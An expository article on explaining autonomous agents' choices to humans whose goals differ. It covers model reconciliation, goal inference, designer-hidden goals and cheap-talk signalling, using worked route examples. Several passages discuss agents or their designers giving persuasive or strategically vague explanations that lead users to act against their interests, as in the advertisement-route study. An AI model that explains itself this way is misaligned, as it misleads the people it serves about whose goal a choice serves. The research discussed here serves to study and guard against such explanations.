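# Explaining an agent's behaviour to a human who has a different goal

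## Why a difference in goals makes an agent harder to explain

An autonomous agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts in them on its own. Examples include delivery robots, route planners, trained game-playing programs, and language models with permission to book flights and run code. People who use or encounter these systems ask why the systems acted as they did, and researchers in planning, robotics, reinforcement learning and human-computer interaction have built methods for answering. Most of these methods assume that the person asking wants what the agent was designed to achieve, or at least that the agent has a correct record of what the person wants.

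The person receiving an explanation may not share the agent's goal or have had a say in choosing it. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) notes that people's and agents' objectives may coincide, partly overlap or conflict, and that the person may be a supervisor, operator, peer or bystander. A bystander usually had no say in what the agent is for.

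A goal is what a party is trying to achieve, including how it weighs competing objectives such as speed and safety. Engineers specify it as a target state, a reward function to maximise or a cost function to minimise. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each situation. The human usually sees only the actions and interprets them using a mental model, which is what he or she believes about the agent's goal, abilities and surroundings.

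*Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019), a paper on explaining agents to people who misunderstand the task, gives two common reasons why someone fails to follow an agent's decision. The person may misunderstand the task's starting situation, its goal or the effects of actions, or may be unable to work out where the actions lead. A difference in goals adds another kind of reason. Someone can understand the task and correctly work out where the actions lead, but still object because the agent's choice is a poor one for them.

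Such an objection usually involves an alternative. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed work from philosophy and psychology and concluded that people usually ask why an event happened rather than something else. The event is called the fact and the alternative is called the foil. A contrastive explanation cites the difference between the two. Foils often go unspoken. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door shut, but a bad one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since the heat would explain either action. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who think that questions asked out of plain curiosity have no foil, but who agree that people typically ask contrastive questions when something unexpected happens.

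### Two routes through a building

In a constructed example, a robot has to cross a building by a northern or a southern route. Its penalty for a route is the travel time in minutes plus *k* times the expected number of collisions, so one collision counts as much as *k* minutes of travel.

| Route | Minutes | Expected collisions | Cost at *k* = 20 | Cost at *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 12 | 0.1 | 14 | 12.5 |
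| South | 7 | 0.5 | 17 | 9.5 |

The robot has *k* = 20 and takes North, but a human with *k* = 5 would prefer it to take South. The routes are equally good when 12 + 0.1*k* = 7 + 0.5*k*, which gives *k* = 12.5. People should therefore choose North if they count a collision as more than 12.5 minutes, and South if they count it as less. "North is best" is true for the robot's weight and false for the human's, even though they agree on every fact about the building.

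Real systems face the same choice. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) describes an indoor robot that minimises a weighted sum of travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. In one illustration, the robot rejects a route that is 5 minutes shorter because it would bring 0.4 more expected collisions, the same gap as between North and South.

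A human who asks "why North rather than South?" may be missing a fact or may have a different goal, and the robot can't tell which from the question alone. Suppose a second human has *k* = 20, like the robot, but believes that the southern corridor is as clear as the northern one, with 0.1 expected collisions. For this person South costs 9 and North 14, so the robot's choice looks wrong. Telling them about the obstacles raises the cost of South to 17, which makes North the better route. Model reconciliation works in this way, with the agent correcting the human's mental model until the plan looks optimal in it. Accordingly, a worked problem in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) gives the human and the robot the same start and the same goal. The human with *k* = 5 asks the same question but already knows about the obstacles, so no fact about the corridor will change that person's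 mind.

### Not knowing a goal and not sharing it

The human may not know the agent's goal, the agent may not know the human's goal, and the two goals may differ. These three conditions are easy to confuse, but none implies another. A human and a robot may both have *k* = 20 without the human knowing the robot's weight. A technician who has read the robot's settings may know that *k* is 20 and think it far too high. A robot that runs on a factory setting has no information about the human's weight, whether or not the two weights match.

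The remedies also differ. If the human does not know the agent's goal, the agent can state it. If it doesn't, the human can still learn something by goal inference, which means estimating a goal from behaviour. For example, someone who knows the figures for both routes and sees the robot take North can conclude that its *k* is at least 12.5, but not that it is 20. If the agent does not know the human's goal, it has to ask, infer the goal or act without knowing it. Neither remedy removes a difference in goals. Mirsky and colleagues similarly write that uncertainty about a fact calls for inquiry, while conflicting interests may call for negotiation. They add that disagreement need not mean that anyone has made an error, since people may legitimately rank values differently.

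There are four cases, depending on whether the agent and the human have the same goal and whether the agent knows the human's goal. Here, "knows" means only that the agent's program contains a correct description of that goal.

- The goals are the same and the agent knows it. The explanation has to show that the choice is the best one by the common standard. It can correct a false belief about the building or supply the arithmetic, and "North costs 14 and South 17" is a complete answer.
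- The goals are the same and the agent does not know it. "North is best for you" would be true, but the robot has no grounds for it. It can give the claim with its condition attached: North is better for anyone to whom a collision matters more than 12.5 minutes. The human can check the condition and will find that it holds.
- The goals differ and the agent knows how. The explanation has to admit that the choice serves a weight other than the human's, and it can put a figure on the loss: by the human's own reckoning North costs 3 minutes more than South. It should also give the reason for the robot's weight, for instance that the owner pays for repairs. The human can then accept the choice, argue with it or overrule it.
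- The goals differ and the agent does not know the human's. The robot can neither call North best for this person nor compute what the person loses by it. It can report the minutes and collisions of both routes and its own weight, and leave the comparison to the human.

An agent that does not know the human's goal cannot tell whether that goal matches its own, so it needs an explanation that is sound either way. This rules out an unqualified "North is best", even when it would be true. A trade-off explanation states what the chosen plan gains and loses on each objective compared with an alternative. It is sound either way because it does not depend on how the listener weights the objectives.

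In any of the four cases, the human may or may not know the agent's goal. If he doesn't, the explanation must also make clear that the goal differs from his, because a listener who wrongly assumes that the robot uses the same weight as he does will take its choice as advice.

### Predicting, judging and being persuaded

People put explanations to at least three uses, and a difference in goals affects each of them differently.

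One purpose of an explanation is prediction. Miller reports the psychologist Fritz Heider's view that people look for explanations to build a stable model of someone or something, which they can use for prediction and control. To predict the robot's behaviour, a human needs the robot's weight and the figures for the routes, but not their own weight. A person with *k* = 5 who has learned that the robot has *k* = 20 can predict its routes without error.

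People also use explanations to judge whether an agent's choice suits them. Sukkerd and colleagues define understanding a multi-objective planner as being able to tell whether its plan is the best available by the user's own preferences or whether another plan would be better. To do this, the user needs the figures for both the chosen plan and the foil (the alternative), and has to apply their own weights to both.

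When the human and the robot share a goal, the human can easily judge whether the robot's choice is good for him. If both use the same weight, the best route for the robot is also the best route for the human, who only needs to check that the robot's map and arithmetic are right. When their goals differ, that inference no longer holds. A person who correctly predicts "North" and takes the prediction as a recommendation ends up 3 minutes worse off by his own measure. The main use of an explanation is then to help the human judge the agent's choice, and an explanation that only makes the agent more predictable doesn't do this.

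An explainer may also use an explanation to get the listener to accept a decision. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful to the underlying model as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some of that faithfulness to fit the listener's knowledge, expectations or preferences. Persuasive explanations can be innocent, since Herman counts ordinary simplification among them. The worry is that evaluation with human subjects rewards explanations that match the subjects' expectations, even when those expectations are wrong. Mirsky and colleagues raise a related concern that people may accept a language model's fluent rationale even if it leaves out the actual basis for the recommendation.

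Miller notes that an explainer may aim to generate trust while the listener aims to understand the decision, and that a less likely but more convincing account might then serve the explainer better than the true cause. These goals for the conversation are separate from goals about the route. A robot that shares the human's weight can still deliver a message that its maker wrote to win trust, and a robot with a different weight can report the figures accurately. Persuasion is a problem when both differences are present. If the goals about the route agree and the robot has planned correctly, a human persuaded by a slick message to take North is still on the right route. If those goals differ, the same message does harm, and a rise in acceptance doesn't show whether the human is better off.

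Justification is similarly ambiguous. In the usage Miller adopts, a justification shows why a decision is good without necessarily describing how the system reached it. When the agent's weights differ from the human's, a justification has to specify whom the decision is good for.

### Why the agent often lacks the human's goal

If an agent had a record of the human's goal, it could at least measure any loss to the human. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) says that agent and user must build common ground about the user's goals through two-way communication. It stresses that a user who has stated a goal also needs a way to check how the agent has interpreted it. In practice, the human contributes little to this exchange.

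People leave much of what they want unsaid because other people fill it in. *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)* (Leahy and Siu, 2024) gives the example of fetching an object from a room where a baby is asleep. Most people would move quietly without being told, but an engineer has to specify that constraint for a robot. Leahy and Siu observe that such expectations mostly concern how to reach a goal rather than the goal itself. Weights like *k* also concern how a goal is reached. Their argument rests on existing psychology, while *The Human-VLA Communication Gap* (Xu and Wu, 2026) adds new observations. Xu and Wu showed participants demonstrations of physical tasks and asked them to write the instruction they would give another person. The more complex the task, the more participants combined several movements into one phrase and left the listener to work out the steps. A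 request such as "I want the objects sorted by color" mentions neither bins nor order. People who omit that much are unlikely to say how much extra time they would accept to avoid a collision.

People often state their goals less precisely than they mean them. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) describe a bank customer who asks a chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects a credit-card payment at the end of the month, but the chatbot empties the current account at once and triggers overdraft fees. They formally define the stated goal *G* and the true goal *G*\* as sets of facts that should hold at the end. The stated goal is misaligned if some sequence of actions open to the agent reaches a state that contains all of *G* but not all of *G*\*, whether or not the agent chooses that sequence. Telling the customer that this was the shortest plan for paying the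 rent would be correct, but it would not address what the customer wanted.

Agents could ask humans about their goals, but they do not reliably do so. When Sikes and Sreedharan gave language models a planning problem and the human's expected plan, and asked them to name the human's true goals, none asked a clarifying question. This is weak evidence about ordinary conversation because the prompt called for an immediate answer.

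A user's goals may also change, or form only after the agent starts work. Sukkerd and colleagues call potential misalignment between an agent's objective and a user's preference "inevitable" for this reason among others, though they argue this rather than measure it. Several test environments now include this difficulty. *UserBench* (2025) has simulated travellers who describe their needs only roughly at first, then reveal their preferences gradually and indirectly. *AcCoRD* (2026), which covers shopping and travel booking, includes preferences that are withheld, flexible, impossible to satisfy or formed only during the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the five language models it tested, satisfied all of the user's preferences in fewer than 30 per cent of episodes, and all five models did worst on preferences that were unachievable or newly formed. Newer models may do better, and the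 users were also language models. Not every failure came from not knowing what the user wanted. An episode also counted as failed if the agent ran out of time or missed the basic goal, and the agents struggled to negotiate an alternative when a request could not be met.

Better questions would close only part of the gap. *Beyond expert users* (2026) compares simulated users who only need to recall their preferences with simulated users who form them during the conversation. Agents recommended well when they were given the complete preferences at the start, but none did as well through conversation with either group. Users who are still forming a preference can't yet state it in answer to a question. In *AcCoRD*, a shopper starts to want carbon-fibre plates in a running shoe only after the agent mentions a shoe that has them. Similarly, the human in the corridor may have no *k* until the robot's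 explanation sets 5 minutes against 0.4 collisions.

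## Formal accounts of explaining to a human with a different model

A planning program can justify its plan using its own model of the task, and most early work on plan explanation took this approach. It suits a developer who knows the program's model, but other people may picture the task differently. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call an explanation based on the agent's own model a "soliloquy". In their theory of model reconciliation, the agent compares its model with the one the human uses to understand it, and corrects the differences that matter to the plan.

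### Three models of one task

An agent that explains itself to a human has three models to consider.

- *R* is the agent's own model of the task, which it uses to plan.
- *B* is the human's mental model of the agent, or what the human believes *R* to be.
- *H* is the human's own model of the task, including the human's own goal.

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2022) write in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that an agent working with people needs at least an approximation of both *B* and *H*. It can use *H* to anticipate what a person will need, and *B* to act understandably and fit its explanations to the listener.

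Model reconciliation uses *R* and *B* but not *H*. In the route example, *H* contains the human's own weight for collisions, and *B* contains the weight the human attributes to the robot. These can differ. The technician, for example, knows that the robot has *k* = 20 and thinks it is far too high.

### An explanation as a set of corrections

The basic theory uses classical planning, in which the outcome of every action is certain. A model lists the facts that can be true or false, the starting state, the goal and the available actions. Each action has a cost, preconditions that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects that make facts true or false. A plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs if it reaches the goal, and infinite otherwise. A plan is optimal in a model if no other plan has a lower cost in that model.

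A model reconciliation problem consists of *R*, *B* and a plan π that is optimal in *R*. An explanation is a set of changes *E* to the human's model *B* such that

*C*(π, *B* + *E*) = *C*\*(*B* + *E*).

Here *C*(π, *M*) is the cost of plan π in model *M*, and *C*\*(*M*) is the lowest cost of any plan in *M*. Every change must also agree with *R*, since otherwise the agent could make its plan look optimal by lying.

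This condition answers "why this plan?" by ruling out every better alternative. If the human names a foil, the plan only has to work in the updated model and have a lower cost there than the foil.

Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate the theory with Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm. Fetch has to tuck its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. To carry a block to another place, it picks up the block, tucks its arm, moves and puts the block down. The human's model doesn't include either requirement for moving, or the fact that tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so the tuck looks like a wasted step to the human.

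The robot could report all three differences, but one is enough. Once the human knows that moving requires a tucked arm, their model no longer contains a shorter plan. Sreedharan and colleagues call the smallest set of changes that makes the plan optimal in the human's model a minimally complete explanation.

Further information can invalidate such an explanation. If the human later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking lowers it, they will expect a separate crouch and conclude that the robot's plan won't work. A monotonic explanation prevents this because the plan stays optimal whichever of the remaining differences the human discovers. For Fetch, the smallest monotonic explanation has two items: tucking lowers the torso, and moving requires a lowered torso. It doesn't include the single item in the minimally complete explanation, so an agent can't always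 produce the smallest monotonic explanation by adding to the minimally complete one.

To find a minimally complete explanation, a program starts from *B* and changes one item at a time to match *R*, checking after each change whether π has become optimal. It tries smaller sets of changes before larger ones, so the first set that works is the smallest. Each check requires solving a planning problem, so to save time the program first tries changes that affect an action in π or in the plan the human currently expects.

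The search for the smallest monotonic explanation works in the opposite direction, starting from *R* and putting the human's false beliefs back one by one. It looks for the largest set of false beliefs that the human can keep while the plan stays optimal, even if the human later corrects some of them. The agent then has to explain only the differences outside that set. In the worst case, both searches go through every combination of differences. Sreedharan and colleagues also offer a faster approximation that replaces the optimality check with simpler tests, such as whether each action produces something a later step needs. This approximation does not guarantee that the plan is optimal in the human's updated model.

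### Correcting a belief about the goal

The theory treats the goal as one more part of the model to correct. A model is a list of statements, such as "the goal includes *f*" or "action *a* costs *c*", and the search can change any of them. *R* and *B* may therefore differ in their goals and action costs.

Suppose the human knows the minutes and collisions for both routes through the building but thinks the robot uses *k* = 5. The robot takes North, and the human asks why. The robot replies that it uses *k* = 20.

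| Model | Cost of North | Cost of South | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R*, the robot's model (*k* = 20) | 14 | 17 | North |
| *B* before the explanation (*k* = 5) | 12.5 | 9.5 | South |
| *B* after the explanation (*k* = 20) | 14 | 17 | North |
| *H*, the human's own model (*k* = 5) | 12.5 | 9.5 | South |

The explanation is complete because North is now optimal in *B*. But it has not changed *H*, in which South is still the better route, so the robot has not justified its choice to this person.

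Sreedharan and colleagues say the aim of an explanation is to get both parties to agree that the plan was the best available decision. Meeting their condition achieves this when the parties share a goal. In one of their shared-goal examples, a robot searches a disaster site on behalf of a commander outside it, and the two disagree about the best path only because the robot has found rubble and new openings that are not on the commander's map. When the parties' goals differ, meeting the condition gets them to agree only about what is best for the robot.

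The technician is a harder case for the theory. He already knows that the robot has *k* = 20, so North is optimal in *B* from the start and the smallest explanation is the empty set. If he asks "why North?", he probably wants to know why someone chose a weight of 20, which reconciliation cannot explain.

The way a model records costs can also hide a difference in goals. Classical planning gives each action a single cost, so South costs 17 in *R*. A human who thinks the robot uses *k* = 5 expects South to cost 9.5. Another human, who knows that *k* is 20 but thinks the southern corridor is clear, expects 9. The correction "South costs 17" makes North optimal in both people's models. The first was wrong about the robot's goal and the second about the building, but neither can tell from the message which mistake they made. The robot avoids this ambiguity if its model keeps minutes, collisions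 and *k* as separate items.

Even then, a minimal explanation may leave the human with a false belief about the goal. Suppose a human believes that the robot has *k* = 15 and that South brings only 0.1 expected collisions. In the human's model, North costs 13.5 and South 8.5. Correcting the collisions to 0.5 raises South to 14.5, which makes North optimal, so the search stops there. The explanation is also monotonic, since learning the true *k* would not overturn it. But the human will mispredict the robot at another junction, where the safer route takes 9 minutes longer and avoids half a collision. At *k* = 15, avoiding half a collision is worth only 7.5 minutes, so the human expects the faster route. The robot takes the safer one because its true *k* is 20, which makes avoiding half a collision worth 10 minutes.

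An agent could run the same search on *H* instead of *B*, correcting only facts about the building and keeping the human's goal fixed. If the human has *k* = 20 and misjudges the southern corridor, the search would find the obstacles. It would find nothing for a human with *k* = 5, because no fact about the building can change their mind. A failed search would therefore indicate a real disagreement. But the agent would need to know *H* to run the search, and even *B* is hard to obtain.

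### What the agent has to know about the human

The agent never sees *B* directly, so it uses an estimate. The basic theory assumes that this estimate is correct and that the human can find optimal plans as well as the agent can. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest relaxing the second assumption by accepting a plan that is close to optimal in the human's model.

For the first assumption, Sreedharan and colleagues let the agent mark parts of *B* as uncertain, including the goal that the human attributes to it, and attach a probability to each. With *n* uncertain items there are 2*ⁿ* possible versions of *B*. The robustness of an explanation is the total probability of the versions in which it makes the plan optimal. An explanation with robustness 1, which they call conformant, works whichever of these versions the human holds. The agent can also question the human to narrow the possibilities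 and shorten the explanation.

Suppose the robot in the building assigns a probability of 0.7 to the human believing that *k* is 5, and 0.3 to the human knowing *k* but believing that the southern corridor is clear. Stating only the weight has a robustness of 0.7, and stating only the collision figure has a robustness of 0.3. Stating both is conformant, but it gives either listener more information than they need, because the robot doesn't know which one it is addressing.

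In *The Mirror Agent Model*, Persiani and Hellström (2022) treat the human's beliefs as probabilities. They represent the agent as a Bayesian network, which is a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities. The human observer's model of the agent has the same variables and links but different probabilities. If the agent follows a definite policy, the gap between the two models is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the observer gives to that policy. The best message is the one that reduces this gap most.

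Applying this to the building shows that an observer can get part of the explanation from the action itself. Suppose the observer gives a probability of 0.2 to *k* = 20 and 0.8 to *k* = 5, and expects the robot to take its better route 90 per cent of the time. After the robot goes North, the probability of *k* = 20 rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. In natural logarithms, the gap falls from 1.61 to 0.37. If the robot stated the weight, the gap would fall to zero. In basic model reconciliation, the human holds a single model of the robot, so North looks like a mistake until the robot corrects that model.

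Persiani and Hellström summarise an earlier user study in which participants guessed a robot's goal from the actions it announced. Participants guessed correctly sooner when the robot announced the most informative actions first than when it went through the plan forwards or backwards. On average, the most informative actions were those that directly brought about part of the goal. In a second experiment, Persiani and Hellström rewarded a simulated agent for revealing its policy through its actions as it crossed tunnels of coloured cells. At the strongest setting, the score for how well an observer could identify the policy rose from 0.30 to 0.51, but the share of tunnels that the agent completed without hitting an obstacle fell from 0.99 to 0.87. The agent's explanations highlight the cells that matter to its decision, but Persiani and Hellström checked them only qualitatively. The network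 has no variable for what the human wants, so it can help an agent reveal its goal but can't be used to check whether the human shares it.

*Model-Free Model Reconciliation* does without an explicit model of the human. The robot has a list of messages about its own model, each with a cost of communicating it. It learns a function that takes one step of its behaviour and the messages given so far, and predicts whether a person will find that step explicable, meaning that it fits what the person expects of the robot. To explain a run of behaviour, the robot chooses the set of messages that minimises

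cost of the messages + α × number of steps predicted to remain inexplicable,

where α sets how much communication it is worth to remove one puzzling step. The training labels come from other people, whom the method assumes to have similar beliefs to the new listener. A possible extension sorts users into types and learns a function for each.

The method allows the human to be wrong about the robot's reward function. In one simulated test, a robot moved through four connected rooms, and the simulated user could be wrong about where its goal was. The test with people used a warehouse robot that detoured to an inspection station because it was carrying a fragile box. The 45 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, read the same background facts, including that the robot had to take the shortest route to its goal. They then watched eight runs, received messages in random order and marked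 the steps that puzzled them.

After the researchers removed seven people who had found nothing puzzling in the first run, a simple decision tree predicted the labels of the remaining 38 with an average cross-validation score of 0.935. The tree also predicted that people would only need to be told that fragile boxes need inspection at the station. They could work out for themselves that this box must be fragile. The corresponding minimally complete explanation would have been longer, because it does not account for such inferences.

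The score is less impressive than it looks because many steps in a run are unremarkable, and the paper doesn't report how the score compares with always guessing the more common label. The briefing and the exclusions also made the participants more alike than ordinary users would be. More importantly for cases where the human has a different goal, participants said whether a step made sense to them and had no stake in where the robot went. A person who understands North but dislikes it might give either label.

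### Recovering the goal behind a request

Model reconciliation brings the human's beliefs closer to the agent's model. In human-aware goal alignment, which Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) describe in *Goal Alignment*, the agent instead uses the human's mistaken beliefs about it to work out what the human wanted. They call a goal misaligned if the agent can satisfy the stated goal *G* without satisfying the true goal *G*\*, the same definition Sikes and Sreedharan use for the bank customer.

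In their example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The plan that takes the least effort uses some poor leaves from the bottom of the cupboard. The user has in mind good leaves that are out of reach, and suggests a plan: fetch a ladder, climb it, take them and make the tea. The robot can't carry out this plan because, unknown to the user, it can't climb ladders.

The robot can still learn about the user's true goal by simulating the user's plan in *B*, the user's model of the robot. This gives the final state *S* that the user expected, in which the tea is ready and the robot has used good leaves and a ladder. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the user's plan would achieve the true goal if the user's beliefs were correct. The true goal then contains everything in *G* and nothing outside *S*. If the robot can reach a state that contains all of *S* with its own plan, it doesn't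 need to ask anything. Otherwise it has to find out which of the remaining facts the user cares about.

An open question such as "is that all you want?" tends to fail, because people don't mention what they have never imagined otherwise, such as making tea with water. The robot therefore asks about one fact at a time. It estimates the probability that a fact *f* belongs to the true goal as proportional to

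exp(−β |*C*(π*ₕ*) − *C*(π*_f*)|).

Here π*ₕ* is the user's plan, π*_f* is the optimal plan in the user's model for the stated goal plus *f*, and β reflects how reliably the user plans. Fetching a ladder wastes effort if any tea will do but makes sense if the user wants good leaves, so the robot gives the good leaves a high probability. It uses these probabilities, along with what it can and can't achieve, to choose the most useful question. It stops when the user insists on something it can't deliver, or when it finds a plan that covers everything the user has confirmed and everything it has not yet asked about.

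Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on 25 standard planning problems with simulated users. To create the user's model, they removed one item from each goal and deleted parts of the action descriptions at random. The agent needed no questions in 13 of the problems. In a problem from Blocksworld, a block-stacking task with few facts in the final state, it asked an average of 6.4 questions out of a possible 7. In the worst case, a planetary-rover problem, it asked about 29 out of a possible 55, which is more than most people would tolerate. The simulated users answered every question correctly, and the agent had an exact copy of their beliefs.

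This method can remove a mismatch when the agent's only purpose is to serve the user, since an agent that discovers *G*\* will then pursue it. But if the delivery robot's owner has fixed *k* at 20, the robot will still go North after learning that the human has *k* = 5, and it should still explain its choice to that person.

*Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan, 2024) measures how far an outcome departs from what the user expected. Goal state divergence is the set of facts that hold in either the expected final state or the actual one, but not both. In their example, a person asks a robot to water plants under heat lamps and expects it to use a watering pail. The robot uses a hose, the cold water shatters the lamps and the greenhouse catches fire. The person and the robot had the same stated goal, but the person did not know that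 the robot could use a hose.

The robot usually can't calculate the divergence exactly, because it doesn't know which plan the person has in mind. Sikes and colleagues therefore calculate the largest and smallest number of differing facts over every pair of plans, one from the human's model and one from the robot's. If the largest number is zero, the outcome can't surprise the person. Their program then searches for the cheapest changes to the surroundings that keep both numbers within set limits. The largest number often overstates the likely divergence, because it takes into account plans that no one would expect. For example, moving the hose to the far end of the greenhouse doesn't lower this number, since the robot could still fetch the hose, so the program would have to remove it.

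Sikes and colleagues count the facts that differ between the final state and the expected one, without weighting them by importance. If the tea robot finds good leaves without a ladder, "ladder used" still counts as a difference, even though the user does not care about it. In the building, both routes end at the same place, so the divergence is zero. They point out that a model can include extra facts about what happened along the way. These would record a collision or a late arrival, but would not show that North delays one person by 3 minutes and suits another.

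### A designer's hidden goal

The goal that matters most may come from a third party rather than from the agent or the user. The technician's question about *k* = 20, for example, is a question about the owner. In *Who Am I Dealing With?*, Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered (2025) extend model reconciliation to this third party. They argue that a true explanation can still mislead if it is limited to the agent, because it draws attention away from the person who shaped the agent and its surroundings. A shopping site may explain a recommendation by its similarity to the customer's past purchases, while the site's designer wants the customer to spend more.

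In the running example, an operator helps a robot choose a route to a flag. The robot wants a safe route with as few actions as possible, while the designer wants the operator to see advertisements along one of the routes. The designer has therefore turned the robot to face left and narrowed another passage with boxes, so the route past the advertisements really is the best one for the robot.

Besides *R*, *B* and the plan π, the formal problem includes the set of starting facts the designer could have influenced and a hypothesis about the designer's goal. A valid explanation has three parts.

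1. The robot explanation corrects *B* until π is optimal in it, as in ordinary model reconciliation. ("The robot is wide and can only pass through wide spaces.")
2. The model update adds any further corrections needed so that every optimal plan in *B* achieves the designer's goal, while π stays optimal.
3. The counterfactual names changes to facts under the designer's control after which at least one optimal plan no longer achieves the designer's goal. ("Without the boxes, the robot could have taken a route with no advertisements.")

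The first two parts must agree with *R*, whereas the third describes a situation the designer could have created but didn't. The first two always exist, because in the worst case the explainer can disclose all of *R*, but the third may not, for example if the designer's goal would have come about anyway.

The algorithm looks for the explanation with the fewest total changes. It starts with three empty parts and adds corrections one at a time to the first or second, trying smaller explanations before larger ones. Once those two parts meet their conditions, it also tries counterfactual changes. If no counterfactual works, it returns the smallest valid version of the first two parts. On 20 standard planning problems, the average time per problem ranged from about 8 to 76 seconds, compared with less than half a second for a minimally complete explanation of the robot's plan alone.

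Caglar and colleagues expect an outside tool working for the user to produce these explanations, because a designer may prefer to stay hidden. The tool needs a hypothesis about the designer's goal, and the conditions do little to test that hypothesis. In the benchmark problems, Caglar and colleagues picked the "designer's goal" at random from the facts that the robot's plan made true, and the algorithm still found a counterfactual for every problem. A valid explanation therefore shows that someone could have arranged the situation to produce an effect, but not that anyone intended it. The formal definition also lets the designer change only the starting state. An owner who sets *k* changes the cost of the robot's actions instead, so explaining that choice would need a wider definition.

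Caglar and colleagues also ran a user study with 120 people recruited through Prolific, in which they intended the robot and the participant to have different goals. Participants saw six scenarios like the one with the flag. In each, a robot recommended the route with advertisements, and the participant either agreed or chose another. The participant then watched a video of the robot taking the chosen route. Videos of routes with advertisements were about 37 per cent longer on average, with each advertisement adding 3 or 4 seconds. Participants were paid a fixed amount, so a longer video lowered their hourly pay.

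One third of the participants received no explanation, one third received the robot explanation, and one third received both that and a designer explanation. This last group was told that the designer wanted the robot to pass the advertisements and how the designer had arranged this. Three scenarios had two routes. The other three also had a route that looked shorter but the robot could not get through.

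| Result | Robot explanation only | Robot and designer explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Mean trust in the robot | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Mean trust in the designer | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Chose the route without advertisements (two routes) | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Chose the route without advertisements (three routes) | 35.0% | 9.2% |
| Chose the impassable route (three routes) | 24.2% | 30.9% |

People who learned about the designer's plan mostly went along with it. In the scenarios with two routes, they avoided the advertisements less often than people who received no explanation. They also trusted the designer more than either other group did. They trusted the robot clearly more than the group without explanations, whose trust averaged 0.74, but the difference from the group with only robot explanations was marginal (*p* = 0.07). Caglar and colleagues report *p* < 0.001 from a chi-squared test of the route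 choices. The test assumes independent choices, but each participant made three of each kind, so it probably overstates the certainty, though the gap between 55.8 and 18.3 per cent is still large.

Caglar and colleagues suggest that the designer explanation may have persuaded people to act against their own interests, citing earlier findings that meaningless explanations can sway people as much as meaningful ones. They favour another reading, because the comments showed that participants had understood the designer's aim. Some took it as part of their instructions. One wrote that avoiding the advertisements might mean "failing the brief", and another could not tell whether the task was to avoid them or to see them.

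On this second reading, many participants had no strong goal that could conflict with the designer's. The researchers inferred from the fixed payment that participants would want to save time, but saving a few seconds per video was a weak incentive, and the official task was only to get the robot to the flag safely. The study therefore provides little evidence about how people respond when serving a designer's goal means giving up something they care about. Caglar and colleagues propose repeating it with bonuses for speed and penalties for choosing a route that the robot can't complete. On either reading, the group that reported the most trust also chose the slower routes most often, so its trust scores are not evidence that the explanations served its interests.

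## Theory of explainers whose interests differ from the listener's

In the study by Caglar and colleagues, the designer gained when people took the slower route, but the researchers wrote the explanations and described the designer's plan truthfully. An explainer with a stake in the outcome might not be truthful. Economists have studied such cases since the early 1980s, using models in which a sender has information and a receiver acts on what the sender says. These models fit a robot whose maker wrote its messages to win acceptance, or a language model whose developer trained it on users' approval.

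These theories do not apply to an explainer built only to report, because it has no strategy to analyse. A robot that prints the minutes and expected collisions for both routes, along with its own *k*, gives the same answer whatever the human does next, and nobody chose that answer for its effect on this human.

### Claims the listener can't check

Cheap talk is communication that doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff and that the receiver can't verify. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much it can convey when the sender and receiver want different things.

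Suppose a human sets how much a robot slows down in a hallway, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the robot can measure how crowded the hallway is. Call the crowding *s*, and let every value from 0 to 1 be equally likely. The human's ideal setting *y* is equal to *s*. The robot gives collisions more weight and would like *s* + *b*, where the bias *b* measures the difference between their goals. Each party loses the square of the distance from its own ideal:

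human's loss = (*y* − *s*)²

robot's loss = (*y* − *s* − *b*)²

Both parties know *b*. If the human believed every figure, the robot would report *s* + *b* to get the setting it wanted. The human would learn to subtract *b*, and the robot would then have a reason to add more, so exact figures are not credible. Vague messages can be credible because, if the robot can only choose between "quiet" and "busy", a false "busy" may slow it down more than it would like.

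Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium, meaning when neither party could gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender divides the range into intervals and in effect reports only which interval *s* lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one.

The intervals follow from a short calculation. Let the cut-points be 0 = *a*₀ < *a*₁ < … < *a*ₙ = 1. A human who learns only that *s* lies between two cut-points chooses the midpoint. When *s* is exactly at a cut-point *a*ᵢ, the robot must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, so its ideal *a*ᵢ + *b* lies halfway between the two midpoints. This gives

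*a*ᵢ₊₁ − *a*ᵢ = (*a*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ₋₁) + 4*b*.

Each interval is therefore 4*b* longer than the one below it. The lengths of all *N* intervals add up to 1, so *Na*₁ + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1. Since *a*₁ must be positive, the largest possible *N* is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1.

| Bias *b* | Most messages possible | Cut-points | Human's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | none needed | 0 |
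| 1/20 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 1/10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.031 |
| 1/4 | 1 | none | 0.083 |

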